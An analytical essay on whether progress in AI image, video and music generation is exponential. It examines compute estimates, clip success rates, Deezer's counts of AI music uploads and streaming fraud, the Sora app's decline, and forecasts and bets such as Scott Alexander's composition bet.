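From DALL·E to Parti, the largest estimate of training compute for an image model rose elevenfold in 17 months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's table, which runs to September 2025, lists no larger dedicated image model after Parti. Stable Diffusion 3 used about as much compute as the first Stable Diffusion nearly two years earlier, so its better pictures must have come mostly from better methods and data.

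On ImageNet, DiT-XL/2 has a better (lower) FID than the older model ADM, although Epoch AI estimates that it used a tenth of the compute. This supports the earlier inference that scale alone didn't produce the long decline in FID.

For video, Epoch AI thinks that Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 each took more than 10^25 FLOPs to train, at least six times its estimate for Meta's Movie Gen. It labels these figures "speculative". OpenAI and Google hadn't published enough detail for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI based its estimates on their models looking better than Meta's and on both companies having more computing power. The estimates aren't evidence that more compute produced better video, because they were partly based on the video being better.

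*MAGI-2* gives enough detail for a rough estimate of training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per training token. With about 28 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the total is about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOPs, less than half of Movie Gen's total two years earlier. The true figure is higher, because the rule leaves out later tuning and attention between tokens, which takes a lot of compute for video. Even so, a competitive model of late 2026 may not have needed much more training compute than a leading one of 2024.

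Training compute for audio models shows no usable trend. Microsoft's VALL-E and Meta's AudioGen, two well-known models, came out two months apart in early 2023, yet Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute differ by a factor of nearly 1,000. In its search, Epoch AI found no image or audio model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs.

### How much of the footage is usable

Longer clips don't necessarily win more votes on Arena. Seedance 2.5 doubled the native clip length of Seedance 2.0, but its Arena rating is only seven points higher, which means it would be expected to win about 51% of votes between the two. The original Sora, which was demonstrated with a one-minute clip, now ranks 48th of 51. However, Arena voters don't have to make a film from the clips. For people who do, the number of clips they have to discard matters more.

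The best-documented case is a 2025 commercial for Kalshi, which runs a market for bets on future events. According to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the agency Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips with Veo 3 and kept 15, about one in 20 to 27. The commercial cost less than $2,000 in total, so each clip used cost at most about $133, including the agency's other expenses.

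TMTPost describes similar waste in China, where eight out of ten clips were unusable in 2025. Some companies employed people just to regenerate the same 15-second shot until one attempt worked. The article cites a report by the brokerage BOC International, which put the success rate of Seedance 2.0 at up to about 90%, compared with an earlier industry average of around 20%.

If that is right, it is a bigger change than most of the price cuts. At an unchanged price per clip, raising the success rate from 20% to 90% makes a usable clip 4.5 times cheaper. Seedance's higher price cancels most of that saving. At Arena's prices, a usable clip cost $2.10 with version 1.5 Pro if it succeeded 20% of the time, and costs $1.84 with version 2.0 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

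The two percentages aren't a fair comparison, because one is a model's best result and the other is an average across the industry. The Kalshi figure is the share of clips that made the final cut. A low share doesn't mean that all the others were faulty, because an agency that needs one shot of a man falling into a pool will discard a second good take. To measure a trend, someone would have to give old and new models the same list of shots and have the same editors judge the results.

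The share of clips without serious errors also depends on length, since longer clips have more time for errors to occur. If serious errors occur at random at a constant rate per second, a model that gets 90% of 15-second clips right will get 81% of 30-second clips right, while one that gets 20% right will get 4% right at the longer length. To double the length without discarding a larger share of clips, a developer has to halve the error rate per second.

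The length at which half of the clips are usable would be a better measure than the maximum length, and would be similar to METR's time horizon for language models. Under the same assumption, a model with a 20% success rate at 15 seconds has a "usable length" of 6.5 seconds, and a model with a 90% success rate at 15 seconds has one of 99 seconds. That would be a fifteenfold gain in roughly a year, far faster than the growth in native length. The underlying figures are too rough to establish such a gain, but they show how much progress could be missing from a table of maximum lengths.

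Any such measure would also depend on the kind of shot. ByteDance Seed acknowledges that Seedance 2.5 still needs work on complex motion and scenes where several subjects interact. A studio that mostly generates shots of one person talking will therefore keep a far larger share of its clips than one that generates fight scenes.

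## Adoption: users, uploads and audiences

People who argue that AI media are growing rapidly often cite adoption figures. These figures measure three different things: how many people use a tool, how much they make with it, and how much of that other people watch or hear. One person with a script can upload 10,000 songs that nobody plays, which adds one user and 10,000 tracks but no audience.

### Music uploads

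The best repeated count comes from Deezer, the French streaming service. Since January 2025 it has run a program that detects fully AI-generated songs among the tracks that labels and distributors deliver each day. The first two rows of the table come from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals* and *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer*. The later rows come from Deezer's own announcements, including *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

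| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Implied other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| Apr 2025 | Over 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| Sep 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| Nov 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| Jan 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| Apr 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| Jun 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – |
| Oct 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – |

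The September figure is probably rounded down heavily. If non-AI uploads were around 93,000 a day, as in the neighbouring months, a 28% share would mean about 36,000 AI tracks a day. Part of the apparent jump that autumn is therefore likely due to rounding.

The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported that AI songs made up more than half of June's uploads, but Deezer claims this only for peak days in its notes.

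The next table shows how well three curves fit the daily counts. The fits treat the dates in the table and the round numbers as exact. All three curves were fitted to the raw counts, so the comparison is fair, unlike the one between METR's exponential and logistic curves. The "typical miss" is the root-mean-square error in tracks per day.

| Curve | Typical miss, data to June 2026 | Typical miss, October included |
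|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5,100 | 5,900 |
| Exponential | 4,400 | 9,700 |
| Logistic | 3,300 | 4,000 |

Up to June, the curves fit the data almost equally well. The logistic curve has an extra constant to adjust, so it should fit best even if growth isn't logistic, and the differences in fit are no larger than the rounding in Deezer's figures. The data also provide very little evidence about a ceiling. Logistic curves with ceilings of 110,000 and 200,000 tracks a day are both typically off by less than 4,000.

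*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the October figure in almost the same words that Deezer used in July, so it may be the June count repeated. If so, it isn't evidence of a flat stretch between June and October. If it is a new count, it appears to show that growth is not exponential and that the ceiling is near 100,000.

A better test is to fit both curves to the five counts up to January 2026 and compare their predictions with later counts. The straight line predicts 69,000 tracks a day for April and 77,000 for June, while the exponential predicts 95,000 and 123,000. Deezer reported 75,000 and 90,000. Actual uploads were above the line but much closer to it than to the exponential. Daily uploads had grown sixfold in the year to January 2026, then grew by half in the next five months, equivalent to about 2.6-fold over a full year.

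The AI share of uploads is a poor guide to whether the number of AI tracks is growing exponentially. Other uploads have stayed at roughly 90,000 a day. If they are constant, exponential growth in AI tracks produces an exact logistic curve in the share, which would level off as it approached 100% even if the number of AI tracks kept doubling at regular intervals.

Deezer's totals also don't match its daily figures. Deezer (2026) detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and Wendel gives a total of over 42 million from January 2025 to August 2026. That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or 118,000 a day, well above every daily figure Deezer has announced. The larger total may include older tracks that the detector found later. If it counts only new ones, uploads are growing much faster than the table shows.

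### What the detector can miss

Deezer's program looks for usually inaudible traces that a generator leaves in the sound. The company says the program is 99.8% accurate, missing about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks. With roughly 90,000 other tracks a day, that is at most nine false alarms, far too few to matter here.

New generators are a bigger worry. When Deezer launched the tool, its innovation chief, Aurelien Herault, told Music Business Worldwide that existing detectors worked well on the models they had been trained on, but that their detection rate "drastically decreases" on a new one. Deezer says its own tool works better on new models and that the company can add generators once it has examples. But songs from an unfamiliar model may still go uncounted at first, then appear in the series as growth once the tool can detect them.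 The tool also doesn't count songs that a person made with some help from AI.

Few other services provide a count comparable to Deezer's. According to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, the French service Qobuz has its own detector, while Apple Music and Spotify rely on labels and distributors to declare AI content. The Next Web reports that Apple Music executives say more than a third of uploads are fully AI-generated songs. Deezer is therefore probably not the only service receiving large numbers of AI-generated tracks, but a growth rate can't be calculated from a single figure.

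### Listening and fraud

While AI tracks approached half of uploads, they remained a tiny share of streams. Deezer put that share at about 0.5% in September and November 2025, and since January 2026 has given a range of 1% to 3%. Listening may well have increased that winter, but the switch from a single figure to a range makes it hard to tell by how much. The range then stayed the same until October, while daily uploads rose by half.

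Even these percentages overstate the audience. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. If AI tracks get 1% to 3% of all streams and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to them is only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The 85% figure is for the worst month, so the genuine share was probably somewhat higher in other months.

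The fraud works because streaming services divide a fixed pot of royalties according to plays. In the usual scheme, according to The Next Web, someone generates thousands of songs, uploads them in bulk and pays for bots to play them. A million plays would look suspicious on one unknown song but might not if spread across 10,000. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that every fraudulent payout leaves less for the musicians whose songs people really play. One American pleaded guilty to an $8 million scheme of this kind.

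Fraudsters need many cheap songs, which only have to be good enough to get past the distributor because bots will play them. Deezer considers fraud the main purpose of these uploads and says that most AI tracks it receives are never streamed. So the number of uploads mostly measures how easy it is to make songs and how profitable it is to fake an audience for them. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and any that nobody had played for six months. If that deters fraudsters, uploads could fall sharply without any music model getting worse.

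The low share of listening isn't a reliable measure of taste either, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its users are less likely to come across them. The playlists of new subscribers also suggest that many people hear AI songs without noticing.

People who know about AI music may be losing interest in it, though better models might change their minds. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which some people switched from a positive view to a negative one between May and November. About a third were indifferent. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year.

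### The Sora app

OpenAI's Sora app is the clearest case of adoption collapsing. OpenAI released it on iPhones on 30 September 2025, along with its Sora 2 video model. Users could put themselves and their friends into short clips and scroll through a feed of clips made by others. The company hoped to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that TikTok and Instagram get, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

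OpenAI's Sora app reached a million downloads in five days, although people needed an invitation, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot*. That was faster than ChatGPT. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives monthly estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures, and Sacra's *Why Sora failed* gives a figure for February.

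| Month | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | 2.5 |
| Nov 2025 | 3.2 |
| Dec 2025 | 2.2 |
| Jan 2026 | 1.2 |
| Feb 2026 | About 1 |

The November peak is misleading because an Android version came out early that month. Sherwood News reports 1.4 million Android downloads in November. iPhone downloads had already dropped to 1.9 million, from nearly 2.7 million in the launch period up to the end of October. Interest among iPhone users was therefore falling within weeks, but Android downloads masked the decline.

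Downloads count people who try an app, not people who keep using it. Sora also did badly at keeping users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app grew to about a million users and then fell to around 500,000. These are evidently daily users, since the analytics firm Sensor Tower still estimated 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026.

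On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who mentioned the company's focus and growing demand for compute. The Sora research team would continue to work on "world simulation", meant to help robots with physical tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power, and that OpenAI was putting business products ahead of experiments. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters to it, but the deal ended before any money changed hands. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the service that developers use.

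The Journal also reported a cost of about $1 million a day. This is a press estimate, not an OpenAI figure, and it isn't clear what it includes. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* calls it a daily loss, while The Decoder calls it a cost. At face value, that is about $2 a day for each of 500,000 daily users. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*, Appfigures put spending inside the app at $540,000 in December and $367,000 in January, so a whole month's purchases would have covered less than a day's cost. But most of Sora's revenue came from people on ChatGPT's paid plans, and the Appfigures numbers don't include those payments.

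Sora's failure shows that many people wanted to try AI video, that far fewer wanted a feed of only AI video, and that OpenAI had more profitable uses for its chips. The failure is weak evidence about the model's quality. Downloads were already falling in January 2026, when Sora 2 Pro was level with Google's Veo 3.1 at the top of Arena's video ratings. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Sora was the creepiest app on your phone* called the underlying model "scarily impressive" and blamed a lack of lasting interest in an AI-only social feed. The ratings of the leading video models jumped that spring, while OpenAI was shutting Sora down.

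Sora 2's unexplained drop on the Physics-IQ test came in late 2025, as downloads began to fall. If OpenAI was serving a version that used less compute, users may have left partly because the clips got worse. That would be a decline in one service, not a limit on what video models can do. If OpenAI also cancelled its training runs for new video models, as the Journal reported, the effect on progress could last longer, because one fewer company would be developing better video models.

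Rival apps kept their users after OpenAI announced Sora's shutdown. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) cites Sensor Tower's estimate that Kling averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March, well ahead of Sora even before the announcement. Kling's weekly users rose 4% to 2.6 million in the week of the news, a gain of only about 100,000, so there was no mass migration from Sora.

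### Figures from developers

Developers mostly report how much their tools have generated, usually as a running total since launch. That total keeps rising even when use is declining. To find out whether use is growing, we have to work out the average rate of output between each total and the next, and compare those rates over time.

Adobe has reported totals for Firefly, its family of image and video models, often enough to try this. The company launched Firefly in March 2023 and announced 3 billion generated images that October, 13 billion in October 2024, and 22 billion "assets" in April 2025. The average rate was therefore about 0.45 billion a month at first, then 0.8 billion, then 1.4 billion. That is close to a doubling every year, and so roughly exponential, but three rates are too few to rule out other curves. The last rate may also include more kinds of output, since Firefly could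 make video by then. Some of the growth came from Adobe building Firefly into Photoshop, where one click produces several variations.

In early April 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in the first week or so of ChatGPT's new image generator, or about five images each. It is unusual for a company to report both users and output, but these figures can't show whether people kept using the generator.

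Google announced in July 2025 that people had made over 40 million videos with Veo 3 in seven weeks, across the Gemini app and Google's film-making tool, Flow. By mid-October it was reporting 275 million videos in Flow alone. The figures suggest rapid growth but are hard to compare, because the first counts only Veo 3 videos, while the Flow total includes videos from several models. Google had also opened Veo 3 to many more subscribers and countries between the two announcements. It also reported that its Gemini image model, nicknamed Nano Banana, had produced 5 billion images within about seven weeks of its release in August 2025.

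None of these totals measures how many of the pictures and clips people kept. A studio that discards eight of every ten clips adds five times as many to the total as it uses. If a better model lets it discard fewer, it adds fewer to the total.

### A deepfake count and its origin

One statistic about AI media does describe exponential growth. The number of deepfakes shared online reportedly rose from 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025, and news articles and security companies have repeated these figures many times.

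The first number comes from a May 2023 Reuters article, which quoted a forecast by DeepMedia, a company that makes deepfake detectors. DeepMedia expected about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes to appear on social media that year. The second comes from the British government, which wrote in early 2025 that a "projected" 8 million would be shared that year. Many later articles dropped the word "projected" and treated the number as a count.

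The increase from 500,000 to 8 million is a factor of exactly 16, or four doublings in two years. Starting from DeepMedia's number and assuming a doubling every six months gives the same result. The detection company Sensity had already reported that doubling time for the videos it found between 2018 and 2020. The match suggests that the British projection was made this way, though this isn't certain. If it was, the growth rate was assumed, and fitting an exponential curve to the projection would only recover that assumption.

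Some versions also include a growth rate of 900% a year for deepfakes, which contradicts the numbers beside it, because a sixteenfold rise over two years is fourfold a year, or 300% annual growth. Real deepfakes have very likely become much more common since 2023, but this statistic can't show how fast. Measuring that would require searching the same sites with the same detector every year and deciding in advance whether to count reposts of the same clip separately.

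### Why adoption and capability come apart

Sora's downloads rose and then fell by two thirds, as we would expect of a novelty even if the model behind it hadn't changed. Suppose a fixed number of people are curious enough to install an app, and each hears about it from someone who already has it. The total number who have tried it then follows an S-curve, and new downloads in each month follow that curve's slope. They climb, peak when half of these people have tried the app, and fall towards zero. Sora had been downloaded between 10 and 11 million times by the end of February and had passed half of that total in late November.

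Costs and earnings can change the number of uploads just as abruptly. If a fraudster earns one cent from each fake song, uploading songs that cost 1.1 cents each to make and upload loses money. At 0.9 cents each, it is profitable to upload as many as the streaming service will accept. A steady 18% fall in costs has therefore taken uploads from zero to the service's limit, and a new rule that halves the earnings would stop them again.

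Adoption also depends on access. Mollick's mock documentary about otters came from a video model that Americans couldn't yet use, so the model's quality had no effect on adoption in the United States. When a company adds an existing generator to an app that hundreds of millions of people already have, usage jumps on the day of the update, even if the model is months old.

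## Forecasts and bets that have come due

Adoption figures describe how people have already used AI media. People who say progress is exponential or flattening are also predicting what comes next, and a few of their predictions are now old enough to check.

### The composition bet

In 2022 image models were bad at composition, which means combining the requested things in the requested way. Given the prompt of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought that truly solving them might be as hard as building human-level AI, and that June the two bet $100.

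Alexander gives the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
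- a 3D render of an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms
- pixel art of a farmer who holds a red basketball in a cathedral

A prompt counted as solved if at least one of its ten pictures was right in every detail. Alexander needed three.

| Tested | Model | Prompts solved | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| Sep 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 3 | Alexander |
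| Sep 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 | Surge AI |
| Jan 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| Dec 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4 | Alexander (3), a user (4) |
| Jun 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the bet's referee |

The bet in the second row was disputed. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander judged that Imagen had succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not generate images of people, so robots were used instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, offered to judge. Its evaluators accepted only the cat. They saw no bell on the llama's tail, nobody recognizable as a farmer, and mostly orange basketballs. Alexander withdrew his claim.

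DALL·E 3 got the cat prompt right in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer prompt in two. It came close on the astronaut prompt, so Surge AI asked professional prompt writers to describe two of the near misses. In one, the fox wore lipstick but the astronaut wasn't holding it. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but one viewer mistook the lipstick for a cherry and another for a tongue.

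By Alexander's count, Imagen 3 had done enough to win in December 2024, but he couldn't reach Surge AI's Edwin Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet continue. GPT-4o then solved all five prompts on the first try. The referee, the writer Gwern, agreed that Alexander had won. He accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which users were also complaining about elsewhere.

A score out of five from judges of varying strictness can't distinguish one growth curve from another. The best-of-ten rule also makes the result flip quickly, at least if all five prompts are equally hard and each picture succeeds or fails independently.

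| Chance that one picture is right | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 99% |

A model can go from almost certain to lose the bet to almost certain to win it while four out of five of its images are still wrong. To someone who followed only the bet, that improvement would look like the "knee" of Kurzweil's exponential curve.

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether Chen would judge that a model had won that year. The 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but none did. (Alexander cites a figure of 62% from prediction markets, perhaps from another site or date.) One miss doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 90% chance fail to happen one time in ten. They also had to predict how strict Chen would be, and some were furious with him afterwards.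 But they were at least a year early. Surge AI, which had just judged that DALL·E 3 failed, said it was still confident that a model would win by 2025.

Neither bettor was quite right about how it would happen. Vitor's side argued that models would need some new approach beyond language models, but GPT-4o's pictures came from a language model. Alexander thought a slightly better language model inside the existing systems might be enough. GPT-4o was a bigger change than that, because it drew pictures patch by patch instead of removing noise. Imagen 3's results suggest that the older approach was also moving toward the same result.

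### Whether five prompts can show mastery

Alexander said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won but denies that winning shows mastery. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a developer could have made extra examples to fix these particular failures. He had already argued in 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that the general problem mattered, not particular strings of words.

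Marcus also looked for new failures and found half a dozen in less than an hour. One prompt asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

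Memorization can't be the whole explanation. In one of Marcus's own tests, GPT-4o was given a prompt that had not been famous and correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A reader also reworded two of Marcus's 2022 prompts to get around any memorized answers, and got correct pictures for both. But the same reader got many errors on a newer one, about a woman writing with her left hand.

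The larger composition tests are better evidence than hand-picked examples. GenEval 2 came out after the models it tested, so they can't have trained on its prompts. The newest got far more prompts fully right than the oldest, which is real progress in composition, but even the best model failed most of them. Marcus's forecast for 2027 looks safe so far, because in autumn 2026 the best image model got fewer than a quarter of GenOlympiad's deliberately difficult prompts fully right.

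But his forecast could come true under almost any curve, because a tester can always add another character or remove another wheel. When Alexander himself asked GPT-4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline and a raven with a key, it couldn't get everything right. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expects models to improve when they can draw a part, check the prompt and continue, though he admits he can't prove it. His comparison suggests measuring how many details a prompt can have before half of the pictures go wrong. Tracking that number would be a much better way to estimate the growth rate than another bet on whether a counterexample exists.

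### A predicted plateau in video

In October 2025 Justine Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, wrote in *There is no God Tier video model* of "a sense that progress might be slowing". Every good model could by then make 10 to 15 seconds of realistic video with sound, and OpenAI's new Sora 2 ranked below Google's older Veo 3 on Arena's leaderboard. Moore suggested that realism might be near its limit, since a clip that already looks like real life can't get much more realistic. Viewers would then choose between models by taste.

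Arena's top video rating stayed level from December 2025 to March 2026, so this forecast looked right at first. But by December 2026 the rating was 155 points higher than a year earlier, a gap at which voters would prefer the new leader to the old one about 71% of the time.

So Moore described the mood accurately, but the plateau didn't last. The theory of a limit on realism is harder to judge from the votes, since people may have voted for the new clips because they looked more real or because they had nicer lighting. But realism still had room to improve in November 2025, when American viewers could tell clips by the leading models from real footage somewhat better than chance, even after researchers had screened out the less convincing fakes. Native clip length, which Moore lists among the benchmarks that people had learned to expect progress on, has also doubled from 15 to 30 seconds.

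Someone extrapolating from early 2025 would have missed as well, in the other direction. The jump from Google's Veo 2 to Veo 3 was equivalent to 420 points a year, or nearly 220 without the sound. The actual rise of 155 points was slower than both, so progress had slowed from its pace in early 2025 without stopping. (Moore, to be fair, did hope for and expect further improvement.)

### A song for the charts

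*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports AI researchers' 2016 estimates of when AI would reach two milestones in music. The median estimate for outputting a complete song good enough for the US Top 40 was 11.4 years, or late 2027. For a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift, the median was 10.8 years, or spring 2027. Only about 40 researchers answered each question.

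The wording of the question made a large difference. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* reports the answers of researchers who were asked for the odds within a fixed number of years. They gave AI a 27.5% chance of producing a Top 40 song within ten years and a 50% chance only within twenty, or by 2036. They gave it a 60% chance of imitating an artist within ten years.

In 2019, researchers appeared more optimistic about the Top 40 song, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's by 2028. That is close to the date forecast in 2016, even though usable song generators were starting to appear by 2023.

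The nearest thing to a result came in summer 2026, when "Rubberz", a single by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100. In mid-May, the betting market Kalshi had given an AI song a 45.4% chance of reaching the chart that year, according to Improve the News' *Will a publicly identified AI generated song chart on the Billboard Hot 100*. Fenix Flexin had denied for months that the song was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated…* (2026) reports that a detector from Treblo, a music generator, rated it "Very likely Treblo", and that the company's co-founder all but confirmed it. Fenix Flexin admitted it a few days later, according to Catlin (2026), *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made…*.

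Number 58 is outside the Top 40, but the researchers were asked about a song *good enough* to get there, and a difference of 18 places can depend on promotion. The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) reports that another song, an AI ballad, later spent three days at number one on Melon, a South Korean music chart, in November 2026. If we accept either song, AI reached the milestone about a year before the median forecast from 2016, but the question is still open if we require the US Top 40 and proof that the system produced the entire recording. On either reading, the median looks fairly accurate and the fixed-year answers look too cautious.

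A place on the charts is also a poor measure of ability. Stereogum calls "Rubberz" "genuinely terrible", and it had an established artist behind it. As with the best-of-ten rule, it was selected from many attempts, in this case millions. Deezer alone had detected more than 42 million AI tracks by August 2026. Chart rules can also hide ability. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) reports that the Swedish branch of IFPI, the record industry's trade body, barred a mainly AI-generated song from the national chart in January. Since July, IFPI has required songs on the charts it manages in several regions outside the US to be "substantially human made". A forecaster who counted AI songs on those charts might mistake the effect of the rules for a plateau in ability.

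Grace and colleagues avoid some of this by asking when a task becomes "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, but nobody can observe feasibility directly. One milestone in their survey is imitating a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift, well enough to fool experienced listeners. Deezer's survey, in which 97% of people failed to sort three tracks correctly, can't settle this because it tested ordinary listeners on unrelated songs. Another milestone is a reading that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's. Ordinary listeners stopped preferring the real recordings in at least one test in 2022, but that doesn't show whether experts could tell the difference.

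### Why calling the top is hard

In May 2026, Alexander argued in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve) that although every exponential must end, people keep announcing the end too early. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made much the same mistake with the growth of solar power. His main example is the S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to language models, which a new model soon exceeded.

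If we understand what drives a trend, Alexander says, we should use that knowledge to predict when it will stop. If we don't, he suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, a trend that is *a* years old has this chance of surviving at least *x* more:

$$P = \frac{a}{a + x}$$

He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old. That gives it a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years and a 22% (2/9) chance of ending within two.

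The formula's result depends on which start date we choose for the trend. Image generators have improved since at least DALL·E 2 in April 2022, so by the formula that trend has about a 30% chance of ending by late 2028. The faster progress in synthetic speech began only in late 2025, so its chance of ending in the same period is over 60%. Alexander isn't sure what the distribution behind the formula means when applied to AI. Even if the rule holds, it only estimates how long a trend will last, not whether the trend is exponential.

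A more serious weakness of his list of failed forecasts is that he chose them because they failed. The same essay notes that the airspeed record has been stuck at about 3,500 km/h for decades, but his list leaves out anyone who correctly predicted that plateau. A long trend also favors optimists, because a forecast that it is about to end will be wrong every year except the last. To compare optimists and pessimists fairly, we'd need a full list of both kinds of forecast, made in advance, and a score for how far off each one was.

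For AI media, a further reply follows from Alexander's own advice to use what we know about a trend, because some of the measures have known limits. Viewers can't do worse than guessing for long, and a test score can't pass 100%, so a plateau in either is certain and often close. Lindy's law is for trends we know nothing about, so it would give the wrong answer here. The reply doesn't apply to measures without a known limit, such as arena ratings or clip length, so a claim of continuing exponential growth could still be true for those.

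In *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a forum debate, one side defends the exponential as a simple model that works over short periods. The other side answers that an S-curve does too, and that an exponential is sure to fail at some unspecified point. The choice of curve hardly affects a six-month forecast but makes a large difference over ten years.

### Errors of timing and of direction

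Alexander's "few months" and the 90% on Metaculus were wrong about timing. The models did what the forecasters expected, but one to three years late. Vitor's bet and the suggested plateau in video were wrong about direction, at least over the periods in question, because the models kept improving when they were expected to stall. The researchers' forecasts for music don't clearly fit either description, and Marcus's isn't due for another year.

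That leaves four settled cases, three of which concern the same five prompts. In these cases the optimists were too early and the pessimists were wrong about the direction of progress, which fits steady improvement at least as well as it fits exponential growth. Four cases are too few to generalize from. Even if predictions of a plateau came true half the time, two picked at random would both fail one time in four. The two here weren't picked at random, because people remember a bet when somebody won it and wrote about it. A forecast of slow progress that came true without attracting attention would be much harder to find.
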